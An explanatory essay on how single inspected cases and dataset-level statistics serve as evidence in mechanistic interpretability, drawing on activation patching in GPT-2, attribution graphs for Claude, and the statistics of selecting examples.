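# Single worked examples and aggregate statistics as evidence in interpretability

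## The two kinds of evidence and what they are drawn from

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, and researchers then have to work out what procedure those numbers encode. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) surveys mechanistic work, which describes what the separate parts of a network do.

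Claims in interpretability rest on two kinds of evidence. An inspected case is one input, component or model that a researcher examines in detail and reports individually. A dataset-level statistic is one number that summarises a measurement over many inputs, such as an accuracy or a mean effect. The field inherited the use of both. Early researchers of image-recognition networks closely examined single neurons and filters, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, while researchers elsewhere in machine learning ranked methods by benchmark scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) have since introduced *MIB*, an interpretability benchmark with two public leaderboards.

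### A language model and its parts

A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. Much of the research on language-model mechanisms uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers and 124 million adjustable numbers, which makes it very small by current standards and therefore practical to analyze in detail.

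GPT-2 small keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token position, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a further block that works on each position separately. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can measure or change on its own, such as a head, a layer or the connection between two parts.

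A list of 768 numbers is also a point in a space with 768 dimensions, so researchers can look for meaningful directions in that space. A feature is a direction, or a learned unit, that they take to stand for a concept, though they may be mistaken. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, examined 24,576 learned features in GPT-2 small, one of which was automatically labeled "cryptographic keys". On their 300 prompts, that feature was almost inactive except in sentences where someone handed over "the keys", which had nothing to do with cryptography.

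### The sentence about Mary and John

Those 300 prompts are examples of indirect object identification (IOI), the most studied task in the field. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, who appears once, rather than John, the subject, who appears twice.

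The names can come in two orders. Write A for the indirect object and B for the subject, and the sentence above, with its answer filled in, runs Mary, John, John, Mary: an ABBA prompt. If the opening is "When John and Mary went to the store", the order is BABA. The right answer is Mary in both. (Whether the model reaches it in the same way in both is a separate question.)

To score the model, researchers usually subtract the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this logit difference because it cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that detects that the next word should be a name. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of them.

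### Probing and patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. The researcher runs the network on inputs for which the property is known, records the activity at one place, fits the classifier to some of the records and tests it on the rest. On the IOI task, the property could be which name comes first. Moghadasi and Ghaderi instead trained a probe to predict whether the model was about to get the answer wrong. Their probe used the 768 numbers entering layer 8 and scored 0.929, which means that, given one failed prompt and one successful prompt, it would rate the failed one as more likely to fail about 93 percent of the time.

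A good probe score shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), probes could detect whether a noun was singular or plural from an early layer of GPT-2, and equally well from every later layer. The scores therefore didn't show which layers the model's choice of verb depended on.

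To find out what a network uses, researchers intervene. Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another and measures how the output changes. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt x and record the output measure, here the logit difference.
2. Run it on a second prompt x′ and save the activity of component e.
3. Run it on x again, overwrite e's activity with the saved version, let everything after e recompute, and record the output measure once more.

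Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the result as a score for one component on one pair of inputs. This is the per-input effect:

S(e, x, x′) = output measure on x with e patched from x′ − output measure on x without the patch

A negative S means that the patch hurt the right answer. The dataset mean is the average of S over all the input pairs in the study:

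mean effect of e = [S(e, x₁, x₁′) + … + S(e, xₙ, xₙ′)] / n

Suppose a researcher patches one head on four pairs of prompts and gets these (invented) logit differences:

| Pair | Without the patch | With the patch | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 1.8 | −1.9 |

The four effects add up to −6.0, so the dataset mean is −1.5. Each row could serve as an inspected case, while the mean is a dataset-level statistic. The mean is also an estimate, since another four pairs from the same source would give a somewhat different number.

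The measured effect of patching can depend heavily on the choice of x′. Wang and colleagues patched four heads in layers 7 and 8 together. For x′ they used the same sentence with the two names swapped in the opening clause, which turns ABBA into BABA and the reverse. Mary is the right answer in both sentences, yet the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, a mean effect of −4.54, and the patched model gave John the higher logit on average. This happened because these heads mostly transmit a position. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) paraphrases the signal as an instruction to later heads not to attend to the first name, or not to the second, depending on where the repeated name stands. After the swap, the signal indicated the wrong position. When Wang and colleagues instead drew x′ from sentences with different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell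 only to 2.45, a mean effect of −1.10. The heads and the original prompts were the same in both cases, so a description of the heads' effect is incomplete unless the researcher says what replaced their activity.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Patching components one at a time indicates which ones matter. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred before, the four heads above pass on where it occurred, and "Name Mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

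Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside the circuit is disabled. To disable a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activity with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit alone then produced 87 percent of the full model's mean logit difference, 0.46 below the full model's 3.56.

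Other definitions are in use. Mueller and colleagues compute a ratio:

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component disabled, so 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour and 1 means it matches the full model. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) measures the distance between circuit and model on each example and then averages those distances. The order matters because if a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on one prompt and 2 too low on the next, the averages agree while the average distance is 2.

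### What counts as one example

"They only looked at one example" is a common complaint about interpretability work, and it can mean at least three things.

A single worked example can be one prompt, as when a researcher patches the Mary and John sentence or draws an attribution graph for it (a diagram of the features, and the influences between them, that led to one output on one prompt). *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, teaches the method on one pair of sentences and notes that researchers use many pairs.

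A single example can be one component, even when the evidence about it comes from many samples. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 samples to test whether each of their three Name Mover heads copies names. For each head, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

A single example can also be one model. All 100,000 of the IOI prompts went through the same trained network, GPT-2 small, so the sample size is 100,000 for a claim about sentences of that type but only 1 for a claim about language models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads directly influencing its output did not attend to the two names, which suggests something more complicated than the smaller model's Name Movers.

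*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats a trained model as one instance, fixed by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and asks which findings carry over to other instances. Trott tested four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. Heads that attend to the preceding token emerged at around the thousandth training step almost regardless of the starting point, but their location in the network varied much more. A study of one Pythia model could therefore have reported a timing that generalises and a location that does not, and readers could not have told which was which from its data alone.

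Adding models helps only if the analysis counts them properly. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred interpretability tools, including a sentiment probe, between 110 ordered pairs drawn from just 11 models. The uncertainty intervals were two to three times wider when calculated by resampling models rather than pairs. The way models are produced also matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers built 61 models with deliberately implanted quirks and found that how easily they could interpret the models depended strongly on the training method.

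Every claim therefore needs a stated population of inputs, components and models. Without one, even the claim that GPT-2 small can do the IOI task is unclear, because reported success rates differ. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3 percent, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reported 100 percent on its test batch, Mueller and colleagues reported 92 percent, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported 79.7 percent. Scoring explains part of the spread. Moghadasi and Ghaderi required "Mary" to be the first word the model writes, which is harder than scoring Mary above John. The prompts also explain part of it. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's set, the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255.

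### Four claims about a mechanism

Even once the population is fixed, a researcher can make different claims about it. For the position signal that the four heads pass on, a researcher might claim that this mechanism exists, that it is common, that it is the only way the model does the task, or that it never fails. Papers easily shift from one of these claims to another, though each needs different evidence.

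Showing that a mechanism exists requires the least evidence. One prompt on which reversing the signal reverses the model's answer is enough, if the experiment is sound and the researcher has excluded other explanations. Such an example is an existence proof and does not show how often the mechanism operates.

Calling a mechanism "common" is a claim about its prevalence, the share of a stated population in which it operates. To support that claim, a researcher has to draw a sample without favouring the cases that work, decide how large an effect must be for the mechanism to count as operating, and count the cases that qualify. A dataset mean does not supply this count. The mean of −1.5 in the table came from three prompts with large effects and one with practically none, but four prompts at −1.5 each would have produced the same mean.

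Further successes with the known heads don't show that a circuit is "the only one". To support that claim, a researcher has to look for other routes and fail to find them. Wang and colleagues looked and found some. When they disabled all three Name Mover heads, the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Movers, took over the copying. Faithfulness doesn't establish uniqueness either, because if a model has two parallel routes to the answer, a circuit containing one of them can score perfectly. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that repeated runs of an automated search on one copying task returned different circuits that did the same computation. They advise against treating any single discovered circuit as the unique mechanism.

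The claim "never fails" is the hardest to support and the easiest to refute. If 1,000 randomly drawn prompts contain no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Rare failures are easier to find by using what is known about the mechanism than by drawing prompts at random. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a circuit which works by detecting the repeated name should do worse when both names repeat, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands anything over. The wrong name then outscored the right one on 23 percent of prompts, up from 0.7 percent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the increase. The original 0.7 percent already made "never" false, but it was measured on fifteen sentence templates, none of which mentioned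 Mary twice before the blank.

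## What one inspected case can establish

One sound counterexample refutes a claim about every model and every prompt, such as the claim that language models never work out an intermediate fact on the way to an answer.

One case is weak evidence of how common a mechanism is. If a researcher draws one prompt at random from a stated population and it shows the mechanism, they can rule out prevalences below 5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, because the result would then have had a less than 5 percent chance of occurring. Anything from 5 to 100 percent remains possible. If the researcher instead searched for a prompt that showed the mechanism, the case rules out only a prevalence of zero.

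In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) built a viewer for reading and editing the activity of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They gave the model five words with their opposites, followed by "undue", and it answered "due". When they replaced the part of the activity at "undue" that stood for that word with the part that stands for "rural", the model answered "urban". This was the only one of the 100 antonym pairs they tried on which the edit worked. The same kind of edit worked on 73 percent of pairs when they swapped countries in questions about capitals. Seeing one success from each task would not have told a reader that the success rates differed.

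The 99 failures are hard to interpret too. When the researchers copied over all of the activity at the new word, instead of only the part they had identified with it, the model gave the right antonym for 80 percent of pairs. So the model usually relied on the activity at that position, and the narrower edit had missed activity that mattered. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence against a mechanism than a successful one is for it.

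### An exact fact about one pair

A sample of one is enough to support a claim about the inspected pair itself. A researcher can run a network, replace one component's activity and run it again with everything else unchanged. The per-input effect S(e, x, x′) therefore has no sampling error, and repeating the measurement gives the same value, apart from rounding in the hardware. A doctor, by contrast, has to compare groups of patients, because it is impossible to observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it.

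Zahedi and her co-authors asked Gemma for the capital of Russia and replaced the activity at "Russia" with the activity at "Japan" from an otherwise identical prompt. When they did this at any layer up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo". When they did it at layer 22 or later, the model still answered "Moscow". This one pair of prompts is enough to establish that, in this case, the activity at "Russia" stopped mattering to the answer after layer 21.

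In a single inspected case, the record of what the researchers changed and what the model answered is exact, but their explanation can still be wrong. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This fits the model using the remaining 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but acorresponding test does not fit. Suppressing the features for the 9 should give an answer ending in 2, from 6 + 6, and the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such numerology.

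### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known inspected cases come from a companion paper about the same model, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In one case, Claude completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

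Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for an explanation. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret than the original but only approximates it. For a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

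To study one prompt, researchers add correction terms for the transcoder's errors on that prompt and fix the attention patterns (how much each head draws on each earlier position) at the original model's values. This "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work alike.

An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement model. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is:

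influence of s on t = activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t on this prompt

The influences on a feature add up to its total input, so the graph explains each feature's activity in terms of earlier features. The full graph is far too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their default settings remove about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

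People then read passages of text on which a feature is active, give it a label such as "Texas" or "say Austin", and group features with related labels. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features. Together with features for naming a capital, these promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues report that this two-step route exists alongside shortcut reasoning. The case therefore refutes the idea that Claude only memorised the answer, though memorisation may still contribute.

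All of this describes the replacement model. To test Claude itself, the original model, the researchers set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activity. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Claude give answers that were not capitals.

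They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Some other swaps needed a stronger intervention, and in those the injected features did not represent a US state.

These results aren't equally strong evidence, because of how the researchers intervene. They choose a layer and hold the activity up to that layer at values set by the intervention, so the rest of the network can't react there. A direct effect on a feature before that layer will therefore match the graph whatever Claude's real mechanism is. After that layer, the prediction can fail, either because mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh the effect or because a chain of steps in the graph doesn't exist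 in Claude.

| Result | Model that produced it | Could it have come out differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled attribution graph | Replacement model | Yes, but Claude may work differently |
| Same answer as Claude on this prompt | Local replacement model | No |
| Direct effects on features before the chosen layer | Original model, with activity held in place | No |
| Effects on features after the chosen layer | Original model | Yes |
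| Change in Claude's answer | Original model | Yes |

Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important check. The Sacramento answer is therefore the best evidence in the case, better than the graph that led to it.

The graphs include the information that attention heads move, but they don't show why the heads move it. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions. A later paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds the missing explanation and confirms some hypotheses that the original study could not test.

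### The couplet that ends in "rabbit"

The second case concerns planning. The researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that opens with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time might write most of the line before choosing a rhyming word, and the researchers expected to find this.

The graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. The same "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for the earlier word "like", where they supported features for making a comparison.

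The researchers again intervened on the original model. Suppressing or injecting planned words at the line break changed the probability of the final word. When they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each position in turn, only the intervention at the line break had any effect. They also let Claude rewrite the whole line with "rabbit" suppressed, and it wrote different lines, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

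The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. This figure measures how well the features work as a control, not how often Claude plans unprompted. The closest evidence on unprompted planning is that they found planned-word features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

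Lindsey and colleagues claim only that their examples are "existence proofs", meaning "concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts". They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it. They also call their selection of examples biased, because their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The philosophers of science Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that explanations of single outputs leave out what matters most for safety. They accept that such explanations can be adequate for the output in question, but people who deploy a system also need to know how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which labelled an apple as a phone when someone stuck a note reading "phone"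 on it. Highlighting the note as the part of the image that mattered does not explain why CLIP relied on the note rather than the apple. Researchers could explain the mistake, and predict others like it, once they had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

This objection is fair if someone stops at one case, but it's weaker against starting with one, because the apple case is also what leads someone to look for such neurons.

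### Structure that is hard to explain away

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) make the strongest general argument for inspecting cases. Both also worked on the two Anthropic papers above. Their first point is that a measurement designed to choose between hypotheses is useful only once the plausible ones have been identified. A physicist can test general relativity against a rival theory by measuring a single number for which the two predict different values, because physicists have already narrowed the options to a few. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines would not have had nuclear physics on the list, and no measurement comparing the listed options would have added it.

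They think interpretability is still looking for the right explanations, since researchers dispute whether "features" are even the right units for describing a network. A single number can help researchers choose between two known explanations, but it carries too little information to suggest a new one, whereas a detailed look at one case might. They also doubt that many of the field's metrics measure what researchers take them to measure. In their historical examples, observation came before counting. For instance, scientists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells.

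A young field needs inspected cases, but it also needs a reason to believe them. Olah and Jermyn propose one that they call the signal of structure. Sometimes an observation contains a pattern so complex and detailed that neither noise nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. The pattern must then reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. They compare this to an informal significance test, in which the observer rejects the hypothesis of noise or artefact without having predicted the pattern.

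The main example is Robert Hooke's seventeenth-century drawing of cells under a microscope. A lens can produce flares and distortions, but not rows of walled compartments. The argument holds even if Hooke looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them, because leaving them out could not have created the walls in the one he drew. That seems right, and it shows how an existence claim can hold even when the example was heavily selected. But Hooke could not have learned from the drawing what share of living things consist of cells.

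Olah and Jermyn's example from neural networks is a set of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. These neurons respond to curved edges, and the weights connecting them form an intricate pattern. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue about what the pattern means, but they do not accept that it is noise. One could add that the weights stay the same whatever image the network processes, so the pattern cannot come from an input image. It has to come from the network or from how the researchers chose and arranged the neurons.

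Saliency maps fail this test, as Olah and Jermyn point out. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification of an image. The map for a photograph of a bird may show a crisp outline of the bird, but this does not by itself show that the network has learned what birds look like, because the outline was already in the photograph. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps with the network's upper layers randomised. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no information from any network, produced similar-looking pictures.

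Olah and Jermyn's rule is to consider every possible source of a pattern before attributing it to the network. The pattern in the Dallas graph has at least four possible sources: Claude, the prompt, the transcoder, and the people who labelled and grouped the features. Those people already knew that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A tidy diagram of that chain is therefore closer to the saliency map than to Hooke's drawing, and it would be weak evidence without the interventions.

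The groups are at least not arbitrary. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) took 15 hand-annotated graphs for the small model Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model a group's description and ten features, one of which belonged to the group. The language model picked the right feature 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.1 percent for random groups and 10 percent for guessing. A group can pass this test even if its role in the computation differs from the one its label implies.

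### How far the patterns recur

Researchers have since traced single prompts in other kinds of model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examines a moment when a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers, outputs "Wait" and reconsiders. The graph traces the word mainly to features that promote expressions of hesitation and features active on the prompt's formatting. The researchers saw similar graphs in other settings, including one where a typo had apparently confused the model.

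The Dallas case has recurred in other models. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the same question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, steering one group of units at a time. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7 percent, while steering most other groups left it around 95 percent. That result adds only one prompt in one model, but Patel and colleagues built graphs for 100 such questions in Gemma-2-2B, half about US states and half about countries. Their automated labelling found a group for the unnamed state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were present but the labeller missed them.

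The labeller was a language model that could see the question, so its labels could be biased toward the expected intermediate step, just as a human's could. The figure of 97 would therefore be weak evidence without an intervention. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right capital and amplifying them raised it, even on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

Zahedi and colleagues repeated the Texas-to-California swap in Gemma-3-4B without a transcoder. They used a "lens", which translates the activity at one position and layer into words. Swapping the states at "Dallas" changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The swap produced the new capital 92 percent of the time across 40 pairs of US prompts, and 98 percent of the time across prompts about other countries. These rates cover only questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 of 46 for the US and 30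 of 51 for the rest of the world.

Their study also found, as the Claude case had not, that "Texas" is readable at two places in the prompt, at "Dallas" and later at the final word, "is". Swapping it for "California" at the final word made Gemma answer "California", and in the US set such swaps gave the new state's capital at most 8 percent of the time. A researcher who had inspected only the final word would have found "Texas" there and could easily have assumed that the model was using it to find the capital.

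In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) found the same split in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, using 1,038 pairs of prompts about cities and the capitals of their countries. Replacing the part of the activity at the city's name that represented the unwritten country switched the answer 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did. At the last word, a probe could read the country with at least 92 percent accuracy from layer 12 onward, but replacing it there changed nothing. An unwritten intermediate step therefore seems to be common in small open models on questions about capitals, and not peculiar to Claude. But these prompts all have much the same form, and they provide little evidence about longer chains of reasoning.

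Later tests of the rabbit case gave more mixed results. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe the original evidence as a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which outsiders cannot check. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged the model's activity at the end of lines with each sound and took the difference between the averages. They then added this difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activity at a single position to push its output towards one of the sounds. Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme at the end of the second line in all of the models, but adding it at the line break, where Claude's planning features were, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

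To test whether models plan for the rhyme when writing a couplet, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in that word again. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading up to it. They conclude that such planning is universal.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) are more doubtful. They traced couplets in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that the models usually begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line ending cause the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme often changed the final word, but the steered lines made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original lines had.

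The same models do plan over a shorter distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an" because features for "accountant" are already active, and suppressing those features makes "an" less likely.

The papers disagree partly because they use different tests. Maar and colleagues compare the rhyme rate with chance, which even slight preparation would beat, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether a line written for one rhyme suits that rhyme better than a line written for another does. Both find that the sound at the end of the first line influences the last word of the second well in advance. The more striking part of the Claude case is that a particular word is active at the line break and the model builds a sentence to reach it. This is much less common in the models these papers study. Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific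 upcoming word in only a small minority of couplets, mostly ahead of short phrases such as "in the night".

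## How the choice of examples distorts the evidence

Researchers usually try a number of prompts, get muddled results on most of them, and publish the clearest case. Because they use the results to decide what to show, the published cases differ systematically from the ones they looked at. Statisticians call this a selection effect, and it biases the evidence even if everyone involved is honest. It is also called cherry-picking, though that word suggests an intent to mislead.

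A case that someone searched for says very little about how common a mechanism is. Searching can also weaken the more modest claim that the mechanism exists at all, because some convincing cases are false. Suppose that on 2 percent of prompts a method produces a convincing but false story, such as an attribution graph that shows a tidy chain of reasoning the model does not use. Each prompt then has a 98 percent chance of producing no such story. If the prompts are independent, the chance of finding at least one false story in 100 prompts is:

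1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

| Prompts searched | Chance of at least one convincing false story |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 300 | 99.8% |

Real prompts are rarely independent. Similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that a search turns up a false explanation. But when one does turn up, similar prompts will tend to support it too, and the researcher may mistake this for independent confirmation. Searches are also often larger than they look, since trying ten prompts at five layers with two intervention strengths already makes 100 attempts.

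### The same example found in different ways

A case supports a mechanism to the extent that the case is more likely if the mechanism is real than if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means the case is no evidence either way.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 60 percent of prompts would give a convincing case if the mechanism is real, and 2 percent would if it isn't. A convincing case from one prompt drawn at random then has a likelihood ratio of 60/2, or 30.

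Suppose the researcher searches 100 prompts and shows only the best one. They will almost certainly find a convincing example if the mechanism is real, but they have an 87 percent chance of finding one even if it isn't. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to about 1.15.

Finally, suppose the researcher picks a prompt and, before running anything, writes down the exact answer the model should give after an intervention. If the proposed explanation is false, the model would give that answer only by luck, say on 0.2 percent of prompts. If the explanation is correct, suppose the model gives the answer on 50 percent of prompts, because some interventions fail for unrelated reasons. A successful prediction is then 250 times as likely under a correct explanation as under a false one.

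| How the researcher got the case | Chance if the mechanism is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the mechanism, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew one prompt at random | 60% | 2% | 30 | 77% |
| Showed the best of 100 | about 100% | 87% | 1.15 | 11% |
| Predicted the answer in advance | 50% | 0.2% | 250 | 97% |

The first two rows could describe the same prompt with the same graph, so a reader who sees only the graph can't tell which row applies.

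A researcher who has already searched for a convincing case can still restore most of the weight the evidence lost. One way is to report the whole search. If a false mechanism would produce about two convincing cases in 100 prompts, finding 60 would be overwhelming evidence. The other way is to run a new test on the chosen case, with an outcome that played no part in choosing it. In their study of Claude, Lindsey and colleagues aimed to run follow-up experiments only after settling on a case. The search that found the Dallas graph therefore does little to weaken the evidence from the later experiment in which Claude answered "Sacramento". That evidence would be weaker if they had tried many swaps, at many strengths, and reported only those that worked. They did report that some swaps had to be applied more strongly than others.

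### Prompts, and how many there were

Few papers report how many prompts the researchers tried. Lindsey and colleagues do, and they put their success rate at about a quarter, though they say it is difficult to quantify precisely. They call the published examples "success cases" and add that the diagrams are subjective simplifications of the graphs.

Knowing how many prompts were tried also helps readers judge the successes. If a method gives a convincing story on 25 percent of prompts, including 2 percent where the story is false, then 8 percent of its convincing stories are false. If it gave a convincing story on only 4 percent of prompts, still including 2 percent where the story is false, half of its convincing stories would be false. Readers should therefore be more suspicious of a method's apparent successes when it rarely works.

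The quarter measures how often the method succeeds, not how common any mechanism is. Even if every readable graph had shown Claude reasoning in two steps, Claude could have reasoned that way on anywhere from 25 to 100 percent of the prompts tried, because nobody knows what happened on the prompts with unreadable graphs. Similarly, about half of the poems showed features for planned words. If all those features were genuine, Claude planned in somewhere between half and all of the poems. Neither range covers prompts that the researchers didn't try.

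### Components

A language model has far more components than a paper can show. Researchers often choose one because it fits the concept they have in mind, and with enough components to choose from, they will find one that fits.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of examples can distort the evidence. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's activity at one layer using a large set of features, few of them active at a time, and then rebuilds the activity from them. The ones they trained on Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features. Among that many, a coincidence with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any one feature should occur about seven times.

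Korznikov and colleagues used a standard test in which the researcher picks the single feature whose average activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, and then tries to classify texts using that feature alone. At one setting, a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50. They then built a version in which they chose at random which patterns of activity each feature responds to, so the autoencoder could learn little more than how strong the response had to be. This version scored 0.65. They conclude that the number of features can inflate such scores, because some features will match a concept by chance.

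The language model itself was still trained, and its activity contains information about language and sentiment. A random feature can pick up some of this information. So a good match between a feature and a concept is weak evidence that the model uses that feature as a unit, even if the information is there.

### The texts that activate a feature most

To find out what a neuron or feature stands for, researchers commonly run a large collection of text through the model, sort the texts by how strongly each one activates the neuron or feature, and read the top few. This is quick and often gives a clear answer, but it selects the most extreme texts out of hundreds of thousands.

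*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how the choice of examples can mislead. The researchers looked at single neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, using one list of 768 numbers to represent each sentence. When they ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through the model, several of the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of a song, and a reader who saw only those sentences would probably have labelled it a song neuron.

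They then ran other collections through the same unchanged model. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top ones for neuron 221 described historical events and opened with a date. The top sentences from novels showed characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection gave a clear pattern that suggested a different label. The top ten Quora questions made up 0.006 percent of that collection, so the first label was based on almost none of the neuron's behaviour.

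Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two people read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern they saw. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether the sentences were the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers), or ten drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both readers saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
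|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

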